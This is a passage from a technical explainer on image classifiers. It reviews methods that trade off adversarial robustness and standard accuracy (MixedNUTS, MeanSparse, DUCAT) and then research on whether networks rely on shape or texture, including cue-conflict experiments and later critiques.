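With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog makes the ordinary network output "truck", while the robust network assigns a probability of 0.6 to "dog" and 0.1 to "truck". The difference of 0.5 is above the threshold, so the combination outputs "dog". For an unmodified picture of a dog, the robust network might wrongly assign 0.4 to "cat" and 0.35 to "dog". The difference of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the combination outputs the ordinary network's correct answer.

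MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's scores with a three-parameter function to widen the confidence gap between its right and wrong answers. Neither network needs further training. Compared with the best single robust network on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised standard accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points.

Bai and colleagues tested the combination with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks designed to get around its all-or-nothing probabilities, which provide no useful gradient. At the time, the combination had higher standard accuracy than any individual robust network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and ranked second or third in robust accuracy. Users can also adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness after training.

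This is good evidence that single robust networks lost more standard accuracy than their robustness required. Some of the gain may come from data, because the ordinary network can be pretrained on much more of it than the robust one. On ImageNet, for example, MixedNUTS uses an ordinary network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

Mixing two networks can't remove every conflict between robustness and accuracy. The combination always chooses one of the two networks' answers, so it can be right only when at least one of them is. It also relies on the robust network's confidence to choose between them. On the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, no method could make this choice reliably, because their bound also applies to combined classifiers.

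### Removing small variations inside the network

MeanSparse, which holds the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack, modifies a robust network after training. For each internal feature, it records the average value over the training images and how much the value usually varies. It then replaces any value close to the average with the average. For example, if a feature averages 2 and the threshold is 0.3, every value between 1.7 and 2.3 becomes 2. These small fluctuations carry little information about ordinary images, but an attacker can use many of them together.

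The MeanSparse paper reports that applying its method to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by less than 0.1 points. But under the stronger attack that dropped MeanSparse from first place on RobustBench, the modified network is slightly less accurate than the original.

The replacement step may explain why AutoAttack overestimated MeanSparse's robustness. Inside the flat range, a small change to the feature doesn't change the output, so an attack gets no useful gradient there. The stronger attack might also slightly lower the original network's score, so MeanSparse's true effect could be slightly positive or negative.

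### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues reported a much larger gain with a method called DUCAT. They had compared networks trained with four methods and found that, for over 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or none did. They concluded that requiring a network to put an attacked image in the same class as the original is too strict.

DUCAT adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During training, an unmodified image of a dog has the target 75% "dog" and 25% "dummy dog", while an attacked one has the target "dummy dog". After training, a final step converts any "dummy dog" prediction to "dog".

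Adding DUCAT to plain PGD training on a ResNet-18 raised standard accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. But DUCAT counts "dummy dog" as a correct answer for a dog image, and an attack that only tries to lower the "dog" score usually pushes the image into that class.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed the *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, which lowers both scores at once. At each step, it puts more weight on whichever is higher, until a different class has the highest score. The table shows the results for plain PGD training and two variants, MART and Consistency-AT.

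| Training | Standard accuracy, without → with dummy classes | Robust without (AutoAttack) | Robust with (AutoAttack) | Robust with (DAWA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% → 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 77.93% → 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% → 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

All three networks are less robust with dummy classes than without them. The PGD version, with 88.81% standard and 29.52% robust accuracy, is no better than a TRADES network with a low weight, which had 89.56% and 37.71%. The TRADES robust accuracy comes from a weaker attack, but the comparison suggests that DUCAT mostly traded robustness for standard accuracy. A figure caption in Yu and colleagues' paper gives slightly different numbers for the PGD version, with the same large drop in robustness.

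Wang, Liu and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights but not which dummy belongs to which class. Keeping the pairs secret gives little protection, since anyone with the network can find them from its outputs for a few images. They also tried a 10-step attack that steers each image towards a randomly chosen class. The PGD network scored 70.23% with dummy classes and 73.02% without them, so the advantage of dummy classes had disappeared even though this attack was too weak to reveal the full problem.

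### When adversarial examples improve standard accuracy

Training on adversarial examples can also make a network more accurate on ordinary images. Xie, Tan and colleagues did this on ImageNet with a method called AdvProp (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2020). They suspected that adversarial training hurts accuracy partly because of batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Adversarial examples and ordinary images have different averages and spreads, so those computed over a mixed batch suit neither kind.

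AdvProp trains a network on both unmodified and attacked images, using separate normalisation layers for each kind and sharing all other weights. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for unmodified images. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large and accurate network, by 0.7 points over ordinary training. A larger version reached 85.5%, and the gains were generally greater for larger networks.

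Adversarial examples therefore contain information that helps classify ordinary images, and part of the usual accuracy loss may come from how training combines the two. But AdvProp was meant to improve accuracy, and it achieves its gain with a network that treats every test image as unmodified. Getting the benefits of both sets of normalisation layers would require knowing which images an attacker had changed. An attacker could also try to fool any detector of those changes, and in the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues, attacked examples of one class look almost exactly like genuine examples of the other.

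Robust networks can also be a better starting point for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, pretrained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, then adapted them to other image datasets. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate after adaptation, including when only the final layer was retrained. This may be because robust training discards patterns that predict labels only in ImageNet.

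These gains show that adversarial training doesn't always make a network worse at recognising ordinary images. They don't settle whether a classifier that is still robust when people use it must lose some standard accuracy, because the gains from AdvProp and the transfer experiments were measured in standard accuracy alone. MixedNUTS comes closer to a counterexample because it was tested for both accuracy and robustness, but it is still slightly less robust than the best single network.

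## The cue-conflict experiment and the texture bias claim

Texture is one candidate for the fragile but predictive patterns that ordinary networks rely on. A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and its fur, and either may be enough to identify the animal. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which one decides the answer when the two disagree. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over an image.)

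In the cue-conflict experiment, an object's shape means the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. A texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur. A picture filled with bottles also counts as a texture, although a single bottle doesn't.

### Earlier evidence

The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn words. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that young children who learn a new name for an object tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture differs.

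Many researchers assumed that networks also recognise objects by shape, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. In 2017, Samuel Ritter and colleagues found that networks have a shape bias like children's, but they compared shape with colour, not with texture. A year later, Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks do not classify by an object's overall shape.

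Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge then built BagNets, networks that classify an image using only small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet includes the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet using only small details, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks depend on them.

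### How the experiment works

Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture. People recognised them much better than the networks did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because these images looked unfamiliar. A fairer test needed more natural-looking images that contained both shape and texture.

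To make these, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which combines two pictures with the help of a trained network:

1. Take a photograph of an object, such as a cat, and a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin.
2. Record how the network's features respond to the cat at each position in the image.
3. For the elephant skin, record only how strongly each pair of features responds together, added up over all positions. This discards the arrangement of the picture and keeps its texture.
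4. Adjust the pixels of a new image until it matches both records as closely as possible.

The result is a cue-conflict image, here a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 assigned this image a probability of 63.9% for "Indian elephant".

The experiment used 16 categories, including cat, car, chair and clock. Geirhos and colleagues collected 10 object photographs and 3 textures for each category, and kept only pictures that all four networks in the test labelled correctly. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so only the other 1,200 count towards the score.

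Ten people each classified all 1,280 images. They saw a fixation square, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise that limited further processing of the image. The paper gives the image's viewing time as both 300 and 200 milliseconds, but only 200 fits its stated total of 47 minutes. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The experimenters told them to choose the category they saw and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

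The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' predictions from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

### The score

An answer counts as a shape decision if it matches the category of the shape, and as a texture decision if it matches the category of the texture. Then

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

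For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that assigned 11.7% of the images to their shape category and 48.4% to their texture category. Out of 1,200 images, that is about 140 shape decisions and 581 texture decisions, so its shape bias is 140 / (140 + 581), or about 19%. The remaining 479 images, which the network assigned to other categories, don't affect the score.

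Geirhos and colleagues found a large difference between people and networks:

| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Other groups have since found similar values for ResNet-50, but scores from different papers aren't always comparable. For instance, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the scores for each category.

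Several controls support the result. People still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and choose the texture. A network trained on Open Images, another photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of the ImageNet networks.

In another control, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the images are made. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) examine this problem further.

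### Training on stylised images

The texture bias could come from the network's architecture or from its training images. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet. For each ImageNet picture, they chose a painting at random from a collection of 79,434 and repainted the picture in the painting's style, using a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images. Each picture kept its original label.

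An image of a lemur or a truck might get the brushstrokes of any painting, so the new texture doesn't help predict the label. The original texture is mostly gone, but the object's shape usually survives, so a network has to use shape to do well.

Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets. The table shows how often the correct class was among each network's top five guesses when the network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

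| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33×33 patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17×17 patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are much less useful on the stylised images, so a network has to combine information from larger areas to classify them well. A network trained on stylised images can also classify ordinary ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images scored 82.6% on ImageNet by the same measure, while one trained on ImageNet scored only 16.4% on the stylised images.

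Training ResNet-50 only on stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so ResNet-50 does not have to be biased towards texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on both datasets together, then fine-tuned a copy on ordinary ImageNet and called the result Shape-ResNet. The table gives standard accuracy on ImageNet and results on two other tests. Object detection means finding and labelling objects in pictures from another dataset, Pascal VOC. Corruption error summarises mistakes on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet pictures, so lower is better.

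| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 81% | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | Not reported | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | Not reported | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

### Evidence for the title's claim

The second half of the paper's title is "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", but most of the improvements were in networks other than the one with the 81% shape bias.

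The network with 81% shape bias lost 16 points of ImageNet accuracy and did no better at object detection. Shape-ResNet was the only network to gain ImageNet accuracy, by 0.59 points, and it also had the best detection score. But the paper doesn't report its shape bias, and fine-tuning on ordinary photographs may have restored some of the texture bias. The paper therefore has no network with both a higher measured shape bias and higher ImageNet accuracy to support the claim about accuracy.

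The accuracy gain is also small enough that it could have other causes. Shape-ResNet started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained for 45 epochs on both datasets and another 60 on ImageNet alone, so it had much more training than the network it was compared with. Hermann and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.6% without any stylised images, almost the same as Shape-ResNet's 76.72%. The 4.4-point gain in object detection is harder to dismiss.

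The evidence on robustness is stronger but mixed. Geirhos and colleagues tested the stylised-only network on distortions it had not been trained on, such as noise, reduced contrast and filtering. It did better than the ordinary network on all of them except blur, and came close to human performance.

On ImageNet-C, the same network was slightly worse than the ordinary one overall. It made fewer mistakes on noisy images but more on images with most kinds of blur, changed brightness or JPEG compression. Joint training improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions and gave the lowest overall error. Here too, the paper does not report shape bias, so the results show that stylised training images can help but not that a preference for shape is the reason.

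### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary ImageNet training. They first checked whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. To do this, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify ambiguous images by either shape or texture. One test used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so shape isn't especially hard for them to learn.

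A more likely cause is data augmentation, the random changes that researchers make to training images. They usually crop a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarge it. A small piece of a cat picture may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. Using the centre of each picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also raised the shape bias of three other networks, but all four became less accurate on ImageNet.

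Hermann and colleagues then altered the pictures in ways that disturb texture more than shape. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. The last column shows accuracy on drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Change to ResNet-50's training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
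| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without reducing ImageNet accuracy. Later changes raised it much further, but ImageNet accuracy fell and accuracy on sketches hardly improved. So a model that classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict isn't necessarily better at recognising drawings.

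The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues took several networks that had learned from unlabelled images, added a classifier trained on ImageNet to each, and tested them. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, gave 37.0%.

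But ordinary training with SimCLR's image alterations gave a shape bias of 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's higher score. This network also had 76.3% ImageNet accuracy, slightly above the 75.8% of the network trained without those alterations. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't always require a loss of accuracy.

Changes to the architecture had modest effects. Replacing convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby parts of the image according to their content, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

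Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Strong augmentation, however, raised shape bias and lowered accuracy. As with robustness, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy depends on which networks one compares.

### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

A network could favour texture because it never detects shape, or because it detects shape but gives it little weight. To distinguish these cases, Hermann and colleagues froze the weights of ImageNet-trained networks and trained a linear classifier on the responses of an internal layer to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

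The classifier identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures from a late layer of ResNet-50. Both networks therefore contain a lot of information about shape that their final outputs barely reflect. The classifier identified shape less accurately from the layers that followed, so some of this information is lost just before the output.

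Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, found another way to bring this information out. They kept only the strongest responses in each feature map (one feature's responses across the image) and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16 to about the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison, without retraining. The strong responses seem to carry more information about structure, and the many weak ones more about texture.

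### Scores for newer kinds of model

Most current image models differ from the 2018 networks in architecture, size and training data. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested several kinds on the original cue-conflict images. These included versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and classifies a picture by finding the best-matching class name. They also tested large vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model that can answer questions about a picture. The vision-language models chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories.

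| Model | Kind | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 28.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer | 45.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Image-text, convolutional | 20.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | Image-text, transformer | 59.8% |
| The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Transformer classifier | 32.1% |
| GPT-4V | Vision-language | 47.9% |
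| Qwen-VL Max | Vision-language | 62.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | Vision-language | 64.1% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | Vision-language | 73.8% |

Learning from captions doesn't seem to be enough to produce a shape bias, because the convolutional CLIP network had about the same shape bias as an ordinary ResNet-50. The transformers had a stronger shape bias, but they also differ from the convolutional networks in size, and ViT-B/16 had trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Hermann and colleagues tested only local attention, so their experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the full transformer design. Fine-tuning on ImageNet nearly halved the CLIP transformer's shape bias, which fits the idea that ImageNet training encourages networks to use texture.

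Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that most vision-language models had a higher shape bias than CLIP's roughly 60%. But when they compared 11 of these models with the image networks inside them, five had a higher shape bias than their image network, by up to 7.4 points, and six had a lower one, by up to 9.5 points. Much of the preference for shape therefore probably comes from the image network, and adding a language model can shift it either way.

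Shape bias also depends on the wording of the question. Different prompts moved it between about 49% and 72% in one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues. Instructions have a similarly limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues asked them to choose the texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

The vision-language models date from 2023 and early 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores in the table may not apply to current systems.

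Some other models come closer to the human level of shape bias. Li and colleagues cite a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters whose shape bias is nearly human. Gavrikov and colleagues report that classifiers built from image generators reach human levels. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models have a much stronger shape bias than traditional convolutional networks, though the balance between shape and texture varied considerably between kinds of object.

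*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from images without labels, on the original images. It found a statistically significant shape preference in all three DINOv2 networks but in only one of three OpenCLIP networks. Each network had a new final layer trained on ImageNet. That layer may have lowered the OpenCLIP scores, as ImageNet fine-tuning did for the CLIP transformer, or the test may have missed an existing shape preference.

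## Whether cue-conflict images measure shape and texture bias

The cue-conflict score shows whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture when the two disagree. In ordinary photographs they agree, so a network that goes by texture in a conflict could still classify those photographs correctly if the texture were removed.

Suppose a network adds up points for each category. A cat's shape adds 2 points to "cat", its fur adds 3, and no other category gets more than 1.5. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always answers by texture and its shape bias is zero. But with the fur's texture removed from an ordinary cat photograph, "cat" still has the highest score, 2 points, so the network can recognize the cat without its texture.

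Geirhos and colleagues measured preference, but they also concluded that networks rely too much on texture. That conclusion needs separate evidence.

### Removing one cue at a time

Tom Burgert and colleagues measured reliance in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They had three objections to the original experiment:

- The textures also contain colours and pieces of shape. A "chair" texture, for example, can include parts of the outlines of chairs.
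- Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all over the image therefore gets more evidence for the texture's category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the original 16 categories. To disrupt global shape (the overall form of the object), they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape (the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

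Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a category from a list or clicked "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| Classifier | Without global shape | Without local shape | With reduced texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
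| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They also concluded that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance, because the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% of its accuracy with modern training and 28% without it.

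The shuffling result is strong evidence against the idea that networks classify by texture alone. The shuffled pieces keep their texture, so a network that used only texture should classify shuffled images almost as well as intact ones, but the standard ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy.

But the same table partly supports the original paper. Geirhos and colleagues had proposed that texture matters more to networks than *global* shape, and the standard ResNet-50 did lose slightly more accuracy when the filter reduced texture than when global shape was removed. With the filter, it lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%. Geirhos and colleagues also attributed the bias to the ImageNet training images and did not claim that it was inherent.

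Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced than those trained on everyday photographs. This makes sense, because fields and residential areas look more like textures than like objects with an outline.

### How much of each cue was removed

The 80% and 28% would be directly comparable only if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues checked this with two measures of fine detail and two of edge structure. On average, the filter left 52% of the fine detail, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge structure. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed four fifths of the texture. Stronger filters also damage shape. Gaussian blur left 35% of the fine detail and 66% of the edge structure.

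The choice of photographs probably also made the network look less dependent on texture. Apart from some added by hand for three categories, they were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such images probably have several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still classify them correctly. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% without local shape. The finer classes make this task harder, so the choice of images may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 62%. The network still depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes.

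Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the edges from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the added edges and 7% with full shuffling. With a 4×4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%, respectively. The edges alone therefore caused between two fifths and half of the accuracy lost to shuffling, although they also interrupt some of the object's real contours. The network depends on local shape, but probably less than the 28% suggests.

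### The texture in the background

The objection about the background is easy to test by painting over the background. Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake did this in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, using a test modelled on the word-learning experiments with children. In those experiments, a child hears a made-up name for an object and has to say whether the name also applies to an object with the same shape or to one with the same texture.

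For a network, Tartaglini and colleagues replaced the naming question with a measure of similarity:

1. Show the network an original cue-conflict image, such as a cat with elephant skin, and record the response of its second-to-last layer.
2. Do the same for an image with the same cat shape but another texture, and for one with the same elephant skin but another shape.
3. Count a shape decision if the response to the first image is closer to that for the shape match, and a texture decision otherwise.

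Unlike in the original score, every trial counts.

A standard ResNet-50 chose shape only about 2% of the time with the original backgrounds. As Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white, every network they tested chose shape more often. With a fully white background, the ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, the vision transformers chose it 70–80% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels chose it nearly 100% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues' classification method gave a similar pattern, so the change came from the background, not the new scoring method.

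These numbers partly reflect overlap between images. The shape match used the same cat photograph as the first image, so the two outlines coincided exactly. Even untrained ResNet-50s showed a fairly strong shape preference. Moving the objects to random positions reduced the preference, but it stayed above chance.

The results were weaker in the version closest to the children's test, which combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures. Some networks preferred texture when the shapes were large. When the shapes were in different positions, untrained ResNet-50s chose at random, while the trained one chose shape more often. ImageNet training therefore seems to make this network more sensitive to shape, even if the network also learns to use texture.

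In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) also removed the background texture and found that shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images. A score that changes this much with the background can't measure only how well a network recognises shape. But people saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose shape, so the background alone can't explain why people and networks differ. Networks may be worse at separating an object from its surroundings.

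### Cues that people can't recognise

Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each category by its shape in cue-conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. The cue-conflict results matched those for edge drawings but not those for silhouettes, so the "shape" in cue-conflict images seems to consist mostly of local contours. Recognition of the textures was also related to recognition of pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

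The two cues are not equally easy to recognise either. In one image, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. To measure how recognisable the cues are, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They gave 66 people a similar task with images from a new test, REFINED-BIAS, which show only one cue each. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between people that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

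| Images | Shape named correctly | Texture named correctly | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 78% | 42% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.80 |

People therefore recognise fewer than half of the textures in the original images, and this alone would produce some shape bias. Suppose someone recognises the shape 78% of the time and, independently, the texture 42% of the time, and picks one at random when they recognise both. They would have a shape bias of about 71% despite having no preference. The measured 96% is much higher, so people probably do prefer shape, though less strongly than the score suggests. In the control where participants had to report the texture, they may also have kept choosing shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

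### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. ImageNet accuracy fell while the shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On REFINED-BIAS, which measures shape and texture recognition separately, both declined.

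Their last objection is to restricting the labels a network can choose from. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for "cat". This greatly increases the number of shapes that networks appear to recognise, but it needn't change the ratio much. The ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues tested had a shape bias of 22% with restricted labels and just under 20% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Restricting the labels also makes for a fairer comparison with people, who had only 16 categories to choose from.

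### Testing shape and texture separately

REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten of the categories, including hourglasses and clocks, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, including strawberries and cheetahs, by texture. The shape images are white contours on a black background. For the texture images, Kim and colleagues cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained.

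The score for each image is 1 divided by the correct class's rank among all the classes, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. The network's sensitivity to that cue is the average score over the images. For example, a network that ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images has a sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

The table compares these sensitivities with shape bias scores that Kim and colleagues measured on the original cue-conflict images. Some are lower than the scores in the original paper.

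| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, a modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29% | 78.3% |

AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 or the standard ResNet-50, but it is the worst of the three at recognising shapes. The modern recipe made ResNet-50 much better at recognising shapes, yet its shape bias hardly changed because it also became better at recognising textures.

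Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s with different training and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. On the original shape-bias measure, more accurate networks had a lower shape bias when only the training varied, but a higher one when only the architecture varied. On REFINED-BIAS, more accurate networks had a stronger relative preference for shape in both cases.

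This doesn't show that using both cues causes higher accuracy, because the modern recipes differ from the standard one in many ways, including much longer training. The pattern also doesn't hold among convolutional architectures. ResNet-152 is more accurate than ResNet-50 and better at recognising shapes, but worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how large an area of the image the network's features can cover, since larger areas went with better shape recognition and worse texture recognition.

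REFINED-BIAS also differs from the original experiment in testing one cue at a time, so it measures how well a model uses each cue, not which one it follows when they conflict. The shape and texture scores come from different categories, so any comparison between them depends on which categories the researchers picked. With less distinctive categories, most of the expected effects of training were no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means the results may not apply to other categories. They also judged the test partly by whether it showed more shape preference after training methods they expected to increase it, which is a weak check if those expectations are wrong.

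### Recognising how the parts are arranged

Doshi and colleagues tested whether a network recognises an object from the overall arrangement of its parts, which neither contours nor texture patches test. They used visual anagrams, pairs of images made of the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One arrangement might look like a wolf and the other like an elephant.

A diffusion model generated the images. At each step of removing noise, the model computed one change to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another to make the second look more like an elephant. The program then combined the two changes so that both arrangements kept the same pieces.

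The test has 72 image pairs showing nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs for which it classifies both animals correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that used the pieces but not their arrangement would give the same answer to both images in a pair and score zero.

| Network | Configural shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
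| BagNet, 9×9 patches | 2.8% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | Not given |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
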